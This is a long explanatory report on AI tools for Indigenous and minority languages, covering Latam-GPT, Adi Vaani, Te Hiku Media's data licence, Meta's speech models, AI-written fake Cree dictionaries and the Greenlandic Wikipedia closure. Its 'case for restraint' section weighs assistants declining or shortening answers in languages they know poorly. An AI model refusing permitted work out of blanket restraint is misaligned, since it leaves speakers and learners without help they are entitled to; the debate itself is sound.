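vgaraujov, in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*, ran an early independent test in Spanish. On CHOCLO, a set of 104,847 questions about Latin American food, places, traditions and people that CENIA also made, Latam-GPT got 39.5 percent right. Meta's own assistant version of Llama 3.1 70B got 37.6 percent. Two newer models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B, did worse, at 31.3 and 27.1 percent, although both are less than half the size, which may explain part of that gap. On a second set of 500 questions, Gemma came first with 67 percent, and Latam-GPT beat Llama by 13 questions, few enough to be luck.

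So the new data raised the regional knowledge score by about two points over the nearest comparison, but training on it may have badly weakened the model's other abilities. On a broad test of reasoning in Spanish, Latam-GPT scored 45.8 against Llama's 61.5. vgaraujov suspects that the model lost old abilities while learning new facts, but can't prove this without the intermediate version. vgaraujov also argues that the collected data will outlast the model, since other developers can use it to improve theirs. For wider coverage, that is probably the better defence of the project, because coverage also improves when an assistant built outside Chile learns about Chilean food.

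CENIA's more concrete work with Indigenous languages is a separate translator for Rapa Nui, the language of Easter Island, and Mapudungun, the language of the Mapuche in Chile and Argentina. A $200,000 grant from the Internet Society Foundation let the team extend an open translation engine that covers 204 languages. Internet Society's *From Rapa Nui to South America* reports that the developers worked with the Rapa Nui Language Academy and collected comments on the translators from speakers and learners. They then released the code under an open licence so that teams working on other languages could start from it. The article says residents use the tool to find health and education material in their own language, but it gives no error rates or user numbers. Lewis & Clark College's *Scholar Helps Build a ChatGPT for Latin America* adds that the communities are meant to take ownership of the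 tool and use it to design their own lessons.

Latin America Reports' *Latam GPT* says the main model will cover the same two languages first. Rodrigo Durán, CENIA's general manager, expects the wider effort to take at least a decade, according to IC Magazine.

### Adi Vaani in India

India's Ministry of Tribal Affairs launched Adi Vaani, an app and website for tribal languages, in September 2025. A consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi built it with three other technical institutes and the states' Tribal Research Institutes. Vikaspedia's *Adi Vaani* says that the team adapted two existing translation models, No Language Left Behind (which Meta had released) and IndicTrans2. Supporters of open release hope that others will adapt released models in this way.

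The Adi Vaani app began with Santali, Bhili, Mundari and Gondi. By November 2026 it translated text in nine tribal languages and also offered speech translation, subtitles, text recognition from images and more than 300 beginners' language books, according to a government factsheet cited in Prokerala's *AI-powered 'Adi Vaani' bridging digital divide for tribal communities* (2026). The ministry wants to make it the national repository for tribal languages. Hindustan Times' *Centre plans national repository to preserve tribal languages* (2026) gives an official estimate of more than 400 such languages, so the app still covers only a small share of them.

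Native speakers supply words, sentences and recordings, mostly through the state institutes, and language experts check them before training. The aim is about 100,000 sentence pairs and 100 hours of speech for each language. By mid-October 2026 the institutes had contributed about 1.39 million sentences across ten languages, an average above the target, but only about 300 hours of speech in all. Many of these languages have been passed down mainly by speech, so the speech data that is lacking is probably what their speakers need most.

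Much of the writing also comes from outside the community. Singh and Kumar, who work at the same Delhi institute, took Hindi sentences from schoolbooks, government notices, political speeches, news and health messages. Teachers and language activists translated them into Mundari, and a second group of native speakers checked the results. The sentences are useful and probably quite natural, but they contain much more of what the state tells Mundari speakers than of what those speakers tell each other. The press bureau lists subtitling advisories and public messages as an early use of Adi Vaani.

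In Singh and Kumar's tests, translation from the tribal languages into Hindi or English was better than translation in the other direction. An official could therefore understand a villager's complaint more reliably than the villager could understand the reply.

### What speakers ask for

Most of the speakers who have publicly said they want these tools also help make them. Jackeline Rapu, who leads the Rapa Nui Language Academy, told the Internet Society that "we are in crisis with the Rapa Nui language" and wants teachers, officials and everyone else to use it daily. Rapu told Context that a digital repository helps young people reconnect with the language. Gopesh Kumar Bharti, a research scholar quoted by IC Magazine, hopes that the Gondi translator will help the next generation understand the language and its cultural and historical significance. Neither is neutral, but Rapu's position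 at the academy makes Rapu's statements better evidence of what islanders want than a developer's guess.

Their requests are also narrower than the case for wider coverage. They want translators, archives and teaching tools, mainly for their own people, and do not ask for a general assistant to write Rapa Nui legends for a tourist.

Surveys of demand mostly concern large languages. *How AI is giving Indians the right to learn their own language* (Chandrasekhar, 2026) cites a national survey in which 57 percent of urban internet users preferred content in regional languages. Chandrasekhar works for a translation platform, and a preference for Tamil or Bengali content is weak evidence of demand for content in a smaller language such as Mundari.

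Usage is a rough measure of demand. Adi Vaani has had about 35,000 Android downloads and has around 6,500 monthly users. The 2011 census counted about 22 million speakers of its first four languages alone, so even if every user were a speaker, fewer than one in 3,000 would be using it. The app is little more than a year old, and some people may want it but be unable to use it because they can't read or don't own a smartphone. Still, usage this low doesn't suggest strong demand before the app launched.

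### Included without being asked

Critics answer that a model can include a people without serving them or consulting them about it. The LLYC study found that assistants often fell back on Western references even when the question came in an Indigenous language. Such a language could still be listed as supported. The World Economic Forum cites a translator in the United States who said that faulty translation apps had derailed four in ten of their Afghan asylum cases in 2023. The Forum treats this as a reason for more data, and it may be, but the apps did cover the language. If they had declined to translate, the applicants would have had to look for an interpreter.

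Better data can't resolve the deeper complaint, that communities weren't asked. AIthropology Lab's *Una lengua no es un evento* (2026), drawing on the Mexican linguist Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil and Indigenous digital activists, argues that a language's people should decide together whether it enters a model at all, and on what conditions. Three weeks later, Update Me's *Desarrollan inteligencia artificial para comprender lenguas indígenas de México* (2026) reported that companies were already training a model on Indigenous languages of Mexico, to give their speakers access to the technology. Unless the companies asked first, a community that objects now can do so only after training has begun.

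Supporters reply that delay also harms people. Rapa Nui has very few fluent speakers left, and some of them could die during a ten-year consultation. A better process later won't help a family that can't read a health warning this winter. Carlos Aspillaga of CENIA told Context that Latin America's chance to adapt existing techniques might end in five years.

This reply is strong where the loss is permanent, since no later model can make up for an elder nobody recorded. But only the recording has to happen while the speaker is alive, and releasing it to every developer is a separate step that can come later. Health warnings are also urgent, but a purpose-built translation tool can translate them without a general assistant learning the language. CENIA's work on Easter Island suggests that asking the community need not take very long. By Rapu's account, the academy and the developers had been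 working together for two years and wanted to continue. But that language has an academy to speak for it, and many of the several thousand others have no such body for a developer to ask.

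## The case for community control

CENIA had an academy to ask before it built its Rapa Nui translator. Supporters of community control think that developers should always have to ask, and that the answer should bind them. They care first about who decides what an assistant learns, and second about accuracy. On this view, a company that took recordings of elders without permission and used them to build an assistant would do wrong even if the assistant spoke flawless Māori, because the decision belonged to Māori. Peter-Lucas Jones, who heads the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, said in Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*, "Ultimately, it is up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori."

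Much of the argument for this view is historical. Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) recounts that an 1867 law made English the only language of teaching for Māori children, and that schools shamed and beat pupils who spoke their own. British officials also counted the tribes in early censuses to track assimilation. When the language-learning company Duolingo sought Māori speech data, Jones objected that the people who "beat that language out of our mouths" would be selling it back. Duolingo had no part in that history, but the complaint is about who profits from a language that Māori had to fight to keep.

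Because this is a claim about rights, test scores can't refute it. They can measure only how much performance is lost when a tribe refuses. If a company's scraped data produced a better translator than a tribe's own, supporters would still say that the tribe should have decided.

### The rights behind the claim

Arguments for community control usually start from Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. The article gives Indigenous peoples the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage, traditional knowledge and traditional cultural expressions, and the intellectual property in them. Its examples include oral traditions, literatures, designs and traditional games.

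That list includes neither languages nor data, although Article 13 separately covers the right to use languages and pass them on. Extending control over heritage to data requires a further argument. A recording of an elder telling a story is one of the forms in which the story now exists, so whoever controls the recording controls part of the heritage. This seems right for a recorded story but is less convincing for a list of common verbs, and building a translation program requires both.

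Free, prior and informed consent is the procedure for putting this right into practice. A community must be able to refuse without punishment, must receive the request before anyone collects data or trains a model, and must understand the possible consequences, including that nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded it. The Declaration also obliges states to provide redress for cultural and intellectual property taken without such consent. At a United Nations meeting, one speaker listed this consent and Indigenous data sovereignty among the principles that must guide AI.

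First Nations in Canada have their own standard, OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession. A First Nation owns the information about its people collectively, much as a person owns personal information. It controls how others collect and use that information, and it can access the data wherever they are held. It also holds the data physically or chooses who does. Possession is the most practical of the four, since a First Nation can do little with data it owns if someone else has the only copy. McLauchlan (2026), in *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI*, traces such standards to the Canadian government's long record of using data to surveil and exploit Indigenous communities.

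The CARE principles are the international counterpart. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published them in 2019 as an answer to FAIR, a 2016 set of principles for sharing scientific data. FAIR data are findable, accessible, interoperable (they work with other data and software) and reusable. They needn't be open to everyone, because a dataset can count as accessible even if users must log in and ask permission. But FAIR leaves open who gives the permission and who gains from the use. CARE is about those people:

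| CARE principle | What it requires | What FAIR leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | The people the data come from should gain from their use | Anyone may reuse the data, and a large company can do more with them than a small tribe |
| Authority to control | The people decide how others collect, govern and use data about them | Permission may come from a university or an archive |
| Responsibility | Users must show how their work supports the people's self-determination, skills and language | Users owe the people nothing after the download |
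| Ethics | The people's own view of harm and benefit counts at every stage, including later uses | A well-described dataset can still do damage |

A team can follow both sets. It could describe a collection of recordings well enough for any researcher to find it, and leave every decision about access to the speakers' council. The two conflict when funders or journals expect researchers to release everything.

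None of this directly binds a company in California. The Declaration is addressed to states and is not a treaty, and OCAP and CARE are standards that institutions choose to adopt. They take effect mostly when funders, universities and governments make compliance a condition of, for example, funding.

### Knowledge without a single owner

Supporters of community control want new rules because the existing binding rules on companies protect the wrong person or nobody. Copyright generally protects a new work by an identifiable author for a limited time. A story that a people has told for three hundred years has no such author, so anybody may retell it. The copyright in a recording of the story often belongs to the ethnographer or broadcaster who made it. According to Local Contexts' *TK Licenses*, work with Indigenous communities on new kinds of licence, which began in 2008, ran into this problem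 because the communities' immediate concern was heritage material whose copyright they did not hold. A museum may therefore be free to license a recording of an elder's voice to a company without consulting the elder's grandchildren.

Individual consent also doesn't protect the rest of the group. A speaker can sign a consent form before reciting a family's genealogy, but the recording also describes cousins and ancestors who never signed one. Māori widely regard genealogical knowledge as sacred, as Kukutai (2024) explains in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, but New Zealand's Privacy Act recognises no collective right to privacy. Companies can also draw conclusions about a whole group from data that each member shared willingly.

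Some knowledge isn't meant for everyone, even within a people. Navajo families traditionally tell Coyote stories only in winter. In parts of Aboriginal Australia, some songs and designs are for initiated men and others for women. A community library can restrict access to such material by season or by reader. An assistant answers the same way all year and can't check a user's gender or standing. Copyright has no category for these rules, and developers can't reliably apply them once they have trained a model on the material.

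Collective control can restrict what people write about their own lives. For example, someone may want to publish a memoir that describes a family ceremony, while relatives object. Most people would hesitate to let elders veto such a memoir. The argument for collective control is much stronger for knowledge that a person holds in trust for others.

### Te Hiku Media

Supporters most often cite Te Hiku Media, because it shows a community building the technology and keeping the data. Five tribes in the far north of New Zealand set it up in Kaitaia in 1990 and own it collectively. According to Te Hiku Media's *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), its archive grew as a radio host, Cissy Midtgard, interviewed elders on a show devoted to the region's dialect of Māori, and staff taped important meetings. In 2013 elders and other native speakers met and passed two resolutions, which Harley's *Teaching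 the machines to speak* (2025) summarises as nurturing the dialect and using new technology to keep it alive.

By then most of the people the archive was for had moved away. About 84 percent of the five tribes' members live outside the Far North, so an archive in Kaitaia was of little use to them. Jones got the tribes' permission to put it online. Using YouTube or Facebook would have been easier, but he and Keoni Mahelona, Te Hiku's chief technology officer, didn't want to give those companies rights over the recordings. They built their own platform, which opened in 2014.

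The speech recogniser came out of a project that Jones began in 2016 to interview native speakers of Māori in their nineties and show a transcript next to each interview, so that learners could look up words. Few people knew the language well enough to transcribe the tapes. A computer could do it only after learning from many hours of transcribed speech, which those same few people would have to produce.

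Te Hiku got around this by starting with text instead of speech. Many learners couldn't transcribe an elder's speech but could read a written sentence aloud. So the team wrote sentences that covered the sounds of the language and asked people to record themselves reading them, which meant each recording already had a transcript. The group that sent in the most recordings won $5,000, and dance troupes and canoe-racing teams took part. One educator, Te Mihinga Komene, recorded 4,000 phrases. In ten days, about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, or 310 hours of speech.

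The team used them to adapt an open-source model from the Mozilla Foundation, and the first version was 86 percent accurate. IC Magazine reports 92 percent accuracy for a 2021 version. Te Hiku later built Kaituhi, an automatic transcription tool, and Rongo, an app for practising pronunciation. A researcher from the Cook Islands, whose language is related to Māori, used the Māori data as a base and reached about 70 percent accuracy with only tens of hours of local speech.

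Komene gave trust as a reason for taking part, because Te Hiku had promised to look after the recordings while the speakers kept ownership. According to ITU's *How AI is helping revitalise indigenous languages*, a US translation company asked Māori speakers and academics for recordings shortly after the first version of the collecting app came out. Te Hiku called this "indigenous data theft". It has since turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data.

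There was also a practical reason for caution. In 2017 a Māori Language Week campaign with Google and Vodafone collected more than 67,000 place names from the public for an app to teach their pronunciation. Waatea News (2022) reports that Google eventually told its partners that its voice platform couldn't recognise Māori, and the app never reached the public.

Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga licence makes it the guardian of the data rather than the owner. *Kaitiakitanga* means roughly guardianship. Te Hiku manages the data by Māori custom, and must respect the people who are its source and return any benefit to them. It judges each request for the data instead of releasing it openly. Kukutai describes a binding agreement that anyone connecting software to Te Hiku's language tools must sign. The agreement prohibits surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data, building Māori text or speech collections,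 and anything else inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty. The licence has separate versions for different tools. Under the *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, people who upload recordings for transcription remain the guardians of those recordings.

These terms depart from the open-source practice through which Te Hiku got its first model. Te Hiku argues that most Indigenous people lack the money and training to use open data, so openness would mainly help companies that already have both. This fairly describes who can train a large model, but it does little for another small community that wants to build on Te Hiku's work without asking. Te Hiku hopes the licence will become an international example, but nobody may reuse even its text without approval.

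It is doubtful how far other communities can copy Te Hiku. By 2022 it had $15 million in funding, according to Mahelona, and much of it came from the state. Māori are about 17 percent of New Zealand's population, and their language has an alphabet and sounds close enough to English for existing software to handle. Jason Edward Lewis, who co-organises a network on Indigenous AI, told the Pulitzer Center that most communities are too small for such "happy accidents". The Makah of the Pacific Northwest have around a dozen speakers left, and a single word of their language can express a whole English sentence. Still, Michael and Caroline Running Wolf, Indigenous technologists, are working on a speech recogniser for Makah, which they hadn't considered trying until they heard about Te Hiku.

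### The dispute over Meta's speech models

Meta built speech tools for more than a thousand languages, roughly as Te Hiku had done for one, but mostly without involving the speakers. Its paper *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023) presented models that recognise speech and read text aloud, trained largely on recorded readings of the New Testament. Meta argued that languages were disappearing and that speech programs limited to a few languages would speed up the loss.

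The fullest criticism is *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization*, a June 2026 statement by the First Peoples' Cultural Council, the Endangered Languages Project and Aidan Pine of Canada's National Research Council. The Cultural Council is a public body in British Columbia that supports First Nations languages, and the project is a nonprofit in the United States. The statement alleges that Meta built voices for four Indigenous languages of Canada from recordings scraped from Faith Comes By Hearing, a publisher of audio Bibles, in apparent violation of the publisher's terms, and then released the models without the knowledge or permission of the people whose voices it had used. It also says that Meta's own researchers reported consulting no Indigenous communities or speakers beforehand.

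According to Meta's paper, the researchers asked Christian ethicists whether the New Testament was too sacred for machine learning, and the ethicists said most Christians wouldn't think so. The researchers evidently saw that a text might belong to a community with views about its use, but they had Christians in mind rather than, say, speakers of a First Nations language.

Pine and the two organisations add that open licences make the harm worse, because anyone can build on a model whose data came without consent. They also report that communities fear someone will use such tools to imitate the voices of members, including the dead. This fear applies more directly to voice models than to translation tools.

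The statement gives one side's account. It includes no response from Meta, which doesn't appear to have published one. Whether Meta broke the publisher's terms is a legal question, and the statement calls the breach only "apparent". The statement is also not independent of the Te Hiku case, because Mahelona contributed to it. One of its other examples is doubtful. It describes garbled US government disaster notices in Alaska Native languages as probable AI translations, but reporters at the time traced many of the phrases to a printed collection of old Yupik texts. The central complaint doesn't depend on any of this, because even if the publisher, Faith Comes By Hearing, had agreed to everything, Meta would not have had the speakers' consent.

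The statement ends with ten questions for technology companies. Some cover what a company intends and how it gets consent before it creates a model, where the data came from (including material in the "public domain"), whether the company consulted speakers during development, and whether its policies fit OCAP, FAIR and CARE. Others cover whether its relationships with communities outlast a single project, how qualified speakers check quality before release, and who weighs the risks. The last three cover what happens when a community objects, how the company shares the benefits, and what it has done for Indigenous languages since 2019.

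The advice to companies, which goes further than the questions, is that community collaborators should own the data and the models entirely, and that nobody should release either openly without clear consent from a community language authority. Consent should also be ongoing, so that a community can agree to the recording and later refuse the release. A company could accept these terms for a translator that serves one language, but they are close to impossible for a general assistant, because one model contains thousands of languages and no single people could own it.

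### Pooling data under shared rules

A data commons is meant as a compromise between open release and refusal to share. Several holders of data pool it and govern it together, agreeing on who may use what, for which purposes and on what conditions. A speakers' association might let schools use its recordings freely, charge a company for them, and keep ceremonial songs out of the pool.

UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a governance research centre, discussed community control with Indigenous leaders and others in New York on 22 September 2026. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) reports that the participants wanted Indigenous peoples to have real power over decisions from the first stages of design. The practical result so far is an incubator that gives five or six Indigenous-led projects six months of online training and mentoring. It creates no binding rules, and UNESCO stresses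 that such projects need lasting funding and skills.

The partners may not all want the same thing. In *Why Responsible Data Access will determine the Future of AI*, The GovLab warns of a "data winter" in which AI developers run short of good data, and presents commons as a way to keep access open. Microsoft, which works with The GovLab on open data, trains and sells AI. A community may join because it wants the power to refuse, while the organisers hope that it will mostly agree. The two aims can coexist for a while, but a commons that turned down one of its sponsors would test this. *Navigating Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, by Verhulst, Harris and colleagues, summarises a webinar in which Indigenous experts also cautioned that a single governance model for everybody would become a form of top-down pressure.

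Michael Running Wolf has suggested a cooperative that would pay communities for their data and speed up research. This would let communities and researchers work together without pretending that their interests are identical.

### Who speaks for a people

The case for community control assumes that somebody can give or refuse consent on a people's behalf. But the members of a people, like those of any group, disagree with one another, and many live far from home. The United States alone has 575 federally recognised tribes, and Traci Morris of the Tribal Nations Policy Institute points out in Tallgrass Institute's *From Tribal Digital Sovereignty to Values-Aligned Due Diligence* that they may have as many approaches to AI.

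The disagreement also extends to Te Hiku. In *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, the Māori ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru discusses its dispute with the translation company, which Taiuru identifies as Lionbridge. Taiuru praises Te Hiku's work but argues that it had a conflict of interest because it was competing with Lionbridge to digitise the same language. Taiuru adds that Māori is an official language that the state pays to promote, and that no one person or tribe owns it.

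Taiuru rejects the idea that a language can be property, but does not side with the companies. Taiuru told Context in 2023 that Indigenous peoples without sovereignty over their data "will simply be re-colonised". A person can believe that nobody owns a language and still hold that a tribe should control its genealogies and recordings.

Te Hiku can reply that it never claimed the language. It looks after recordings that particular people entrusted to it, and its authority comes from them and from the five tribes. Te Whata, a data platform for Māori tribes, similarly limits who can speak for a tribe's data. Its *Terms of use* require an information manager to warrant that a tribe has authorised him or her, and to use the platform only in relation to that tribe.

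This works for archives but much less well for a whole language. Jones says that Māori should decide about Siri, but it isn't obvious who would hold the vote or whether a young Māori speaker in Sydney would have one. Supporters can fairly answer that countries are divided too, and that this doesn't entitle foreign companies to make their laws. But countries have procedures for settling disputes, and many peoples have none for their language. A company told to get consent may then look for whoever is most likely to agree. One of the ten questions, about how a company verifies that the speakers it works with have a mandate, addresses this problem. If nobody has a mandate, the principle gives a developer a reason to wait but doesn't specify for how long.

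### When speakers want the tools

Waiting does harm, and the people harmed may not be those who chose to wait. Taiuru argues in Te Ao Māori News' *Te Wiki o Te Reo Māori* (2025) that young people won't use Māori in places that don't support it. Māori was barely used on social media until the platforms supported it, and then its use grew. Te Hiku concedes in its own account that communities that restrict access to knowledge to protect it may also keep it from their own people, which stops it from being passed on.

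A community's own tools fill only part of the gap. Kevin Scannell, a computer scientist who works on Irish, told the Pulitzer Center that a website that reads text aloud isn't the same as having the feature on everybody's phone, and Apple and Google control the software on those phones. Te Hiku accepts this, and wrote its data licence partly to set terms for when it has to work with such companies. On this view, community control means negotiating the conditions under which companies use the language, rather than keeping it out of their products. But in 2022 no other organisation had yet used the licence, so the approach had not been tested in a deal with a company.

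For Māori, the question of community control is partly out of date. Despite Te Hiku's refusals, OpenAI trained Whisper, the speech recogniser it released in 2022, on 1,381 hours of Māori audio from the web, more than four times what Te Hiku collected in its ten-day competition. Ngahiwi Apanui, head of the Māori Language Commission, has told people who fear the technology that the horse has already bolted, because AI already translates Māori.

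Refusal has greater consequences for a language with almost nothing online, because its speakers may then get no tool at all. Some speakers still want the choice to refuse. CODI's *Celebrating Indigenous Voices, Languages and Rights in the Digital Age* describes a 2026 workshop in Chiapas, Mexico, where Mayan language activists saw possible benefits in AI but felt under pressure to develop it. They wanted to pause and decide on their own timeline. These activists aren't a representative sample of Mayan speakers, and a teenager in the same town might prefer a working translator this year. Neither a company nor the activists can assume they know what that teenager wants.

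Some projects avoid the choice by starting small. Lee Palamo, a designer from the Ngāti Awa tribe, is building a conversational program for people who feel shy about speaking Māori. It is called Oriwa, after a grandmother. Palamo began with one tribe's dialect and a relative as cultural adviser, and 20 people tried the program at a workshop. A program like this can give learners practice without giving the language to a general assistant, but it won't help them with tasks such as writing a school essay on volcanoes.

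### What can be enforced after scraping

Taiuru retells a story in which the hero Māui asks his aunt, Hine-Roriki, to call up the wind so he can win a race. When she refuses, he traps her voice in a gourd, uses it to call the wind himself, and won't give it back. Taiuru takes this as a warning about voice recording.

Training a model makes the problem worse. As a model learns from a text, it slightly adjusts billions of numbers, and every other text changes the same numbers, so the model contains no separate passage that a developer could cut out afterwards. A developer can delete a story from the collection and leave it out of the next model. Removing it from the current model means training again without it, at great expense, or using "unlearning" methods that may suppress an answer without removing all the information behind it. If the developer has already released the model for download,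 neither option changes the copies other people have.

A community has to act before training, and each available tool covers only part of the problem. A licence works well against those who sign it. If a company connects to Te Hiku's tools and uses them to build a Māori dataset, Te Hiku can cut off its access and sue for breach of contract. A company that copies Māori text from a public website has signed nothing, so a licence then depends mainly on copyright, which the community may not hold and which has exceptions. Creative Commons, whose licences many archives use, states that its licences don't govern uses those exceptions allow. In the United States, AI companies argue that training is one of these uses. The community also has to discover the copying, which is hard when developers don't publish their data.

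Traditional Knowledge labels are meant for material that a community doesn't legally own. They are digital tags, managed by the organisation Local Contexts, that show where an item comes from and how its people want others to treat it. Some mark a story as being for a certain season, or for women or men only. The Passamaquoddy, a people of north-eastern North America, have labelled wax-cylinder recordings of their songs and speech, made in 1890 and held in the Library of Congress. Kukutai notes that the labels aren't legally enforceable, but they give clear instructions to institutions that want to behave well. The labels work only if somebody reads them, and software that scrapes a page may keep the text and lose the tag. A developer could program the software to skip labelled items, but no law requires it. Institutions have also been slow to adopt the labels. In March 2026 Te Papa, New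 Zealand's national museum, listed its work on them as "exploratory only".

Access controls do more because they prevent copying. The Māori company Āhau makes a family history app that stores encrypted data on users' devices or on a computer that belongs to the family group, and the company keeps no copy. Pine and the two organisations advise communities to block scrapers and to consider closing some material to the public. Any such control also shuts out some people who have a right to the material, especially relatives who live far away. Access controls also can't stop an authorised user from leaking a file or retrieve material that is already public.

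When a community runs a model on its own computers, its new data stays there. Participants in a 2026 programme at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, designed tools that send no data outside the local network, including one for school teachers. In Hill's *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (2026), Amber Craig describes a plan at Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place, to bring back data about its land and water and host it there. But a community that starts from an openly released model also inherits what that model learned from the web, including stereotypes. Running a local model also doesn't change the answers ChatGPT gives everyone else.

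Community control is nearly hopeless for text already on the web, unless a government changes the law or developers choose to honour requests. Even clear ownership offers limited protection. Husband (2026) reports in *Dame Hinewehi Mohi* that AI companies used well-known New Zealand and Australian songs without permission. Communities have more control over unpublished material, such as elders' interviews, family archives and everyday speech. This is the material that assistants lack most, and a community can still refuse to share it or agree on conditions.

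None of these tools was designed to deal with what travel writers, missionaries and officials have written about a people, which that people can't withhold. If a people withholds its own recordings and the assistant still answers questions about it, the answers will come from those outsiders' accounts.

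## The case for restraint

An assistant may describe a people from travel pages and missionary texts even if that people withholds its own material. Supporters of restraint would then prefer a short account to a long one, because they believe that fluent output does more harm than none where an assistant knows little. They want the assistant to admit what it doesn't know and send users to people who speak the language or live in the culture.

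Few people defend restraint as a general policy. Those who come closest are mostly language workers objecting to particular products. Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic coordinates work on Anishinaabemowin, the Ojibwe language, for the Anishinabek Nation in Ontario. As Becking reports in *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern*, McLeod-Shabogesic thinks AI may someday become a valuable resource for the language but isn't one yet. That objection will weaken as models improve. But the warning about machine-written text in *Indigenous language technology in the age of machine learning* will still apply, because even flawless text of this kind would make the web a poorer record of how people speak.

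Restraint, which is easily confused with community control, concerns what an assistant produces rather than who decides. A tribal council could approve an assistant that writes bad Ojibwe, and a company could, without consulting any speakers, stop its assistant from writing Ojibwe. People who are wary of AI often care more about who decides than about the output. The Endangered Languages Project's *ELP Statement on Our Use of AI Tools*, for example, appeals to communities' right to decide.

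### How a false word gets into the next model

If an assistant gets a French word wrong, millions of people could notice. In a small language, the person reading the answer is often a learner who asked because they didn't know the word. Learners then repeat the mistake. McLeod-Shabogesic worries about beginners who trust such material, get discouraged when it turns out to be wrong, and have to unlearn it.

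Mistakes can also return to the training data. For Greenlandic, the loop would run like this:

1. A developer trains a model on the little Greenlandic text there is. The model produces sentences that look Greenlandic but often mean nothing.
2. Someone who can't read Greenlandic uses the model to write an encyclopedia article and posts it.
3. The article stays up because hardly anyone who could spot the fault ever reads it.
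4. Another developer collects Greenlandic text from the web, including the article, and the next model learns its invented words as if people used them.

The second and third steps happened on the Greenlandic Wikipedia. In September 2025, Wikipedia's Language Committee decided to close it. A committee member gave the reasons in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025). Most articles were short or unintelligible. Experimental translation programs, and later tools like Google Translate, had often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language. The one active administrator, who had studied Greenlandic academically, had to find and delete this text.

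The committee member's first reason for closing the Greenlandic Wikipedia was that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in twenty years, although Greenlandic, or Kalaallisut, has tens of thousands of speakers. People in Greenland also seemed to dislike the project. Nonsensical machine-made text was another reason, but an edition with a hundred active editors might have coped with it. The case shows how exposed a language is to such text when few of its speakers take part. Most Indigenous languages have fewer speakers than Greenlandic and less official backing.

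There is less evidence for the fourth step. Wikipedia is an important source because many small languages have little other text apart from the Bible. A thousand nonsense articles would be a tiny fraction of the seven million in the English edition, but they could outnumber the good ones in a small edition. Developers filter out junk, but a filter has to learn what good Greenlandic looks like from the same small stock of text, so it may let fluent nonsense through. The committee didn't need to show that learning from these articles had made any model worse, and it didn't try. The full loop is therefore plausible but unproven for Greenlandic.

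Closing the Greenlandic Wikipedia removes one place where false text collects. It also takes down any good articles, although the committee allowed editors to move them to the Incubator, a site for trial editions. Anyone can still use a translation program to produce bad Greenlandic and post it elsewhere.

### Beavers for sale as "time"

Some people apparently sell such text. Amazon offered a series of vocabulary books with near-identical covers for Plains Cree, Ojibwe, Blackfoot and other languages, at 45 to 65 Canadian dollars each. The Plains Cree volumes were supposedly by a distinguished expert named Thomas Bear. APTN News reporters showed sample text to Kevin Lewis, a Plains Cree instructor from the Ministikwan Lake Cree Nation, for the article *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book*. Lewis had never heard of Bear, although teachers in the field mostly know one another.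 He noticed within seconds that something was wrong with the text. One of the books was about adjectives, which Lewis pointed out Cree doesn't really have.

The linguist Antti Arppe went through the opening entries word by word. In a technical report, Arppe (2024), in *AI – Artificial Idiocy, not Intelligence*, judged five of the first eight verbs and three of the first seven nouns entirely wrong:

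| Cree word | Meaning in the book | Actual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *amisk* | time | beaver |
| *êkwa* | thing | and |
| *mîcisow* | get | he or she has a meal |
| *itêw* | be | he or she speaks to someone |
| *miyo* | do | good, well |

Most of these are real Cree words, which makes the book more dangerous for a beginner than gibberish would be, because someone who looked up *amisk* elsewhere would find it. The example sentences mostly didn't follow Cree grammar, in which a verb's ending shows who is acting.

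Arppe then asked the free version of ChatGPT for common Cree verbs and adjectives with example sentences, and got text much like the book's. ChatGPT translated *mīcisow* correctly as "to eat" in one answer but as "good" in another. It translated *nīhithaw* first as "to sleep" and later as "happy". A user who knew no Cree could have caught this by asking twice, but few beginners would think to. Arppe also asked for a thousand nouns and got a shorter list of similar quality, with a note that a thousand would be too extensive.

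This resemblance is the main evidence that AI wrote the books. APTN News also ran the introduction through three AI detectors, which all rated it 100 percent machine-written, but such detectors are unreliable. Nobody has publicly identified the seller. Arppe's test used a 2024 model, and newer models may be better at Cree.

After APTN News contacted Amazon, the company removed the adjectives book and several others. An Ojibwe series under the name Noah Whitecloud became unavailable after an outcry but returned under new listings. In March 2026, CBC News' *Be wary of AI-generated content on Indigenous cultures, say experts* described AI-made dictionaries and elders' teachings still circulating online. Removing fakes one at a time evidently doesn't keep up with new ones, which is a fair argument for stopping them earlier. If ChatGPT had declined to write Cree sentences, the seller would have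 needed another tool or a Cree speaker.

Lewis would instead answer the fakes with more real courses, including online ones, since many Cree people live in cities and want to learn. Fake dictionaries sell partly because shops have too few good ones, and an assistant that declined to help with Cree wouldn't change that.

### The Alaska papers

A company can also sell unusable translations without AI. In September 2022, the remnants of Typhoon Merbok flooded Alaska's west coast, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) hired a California company, Accent on Languages, to translate instructions for claiming aid into Yup'ik and Iñupiaq. One of the translated documents contained the line that became the title of Thiessen (2023), *'Your husband is a polar bear, skinny'*. A brochure meant to be in Iñupiaq was printed in the script of Inuktitut, a language of northern Canada, and Inuktitut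 speakers couldn't understand it either.

Reporting from the time suggests that a person produced these papers, which Pine and the two organisations took for AI translations. KYUK, the region's public radio station, broke the story in January 2023 with *Lost in Translation*, for which the linguist Gary Holton examined some of the papers. Holton recognised whole phrases from folklore and interviews that Ekaterina Rubtsova had collected in the Russian Far East in the 1940s. Text that should have described business loans was about drawing a line on the ice. Someone had copied the phrases and put them in a random order.

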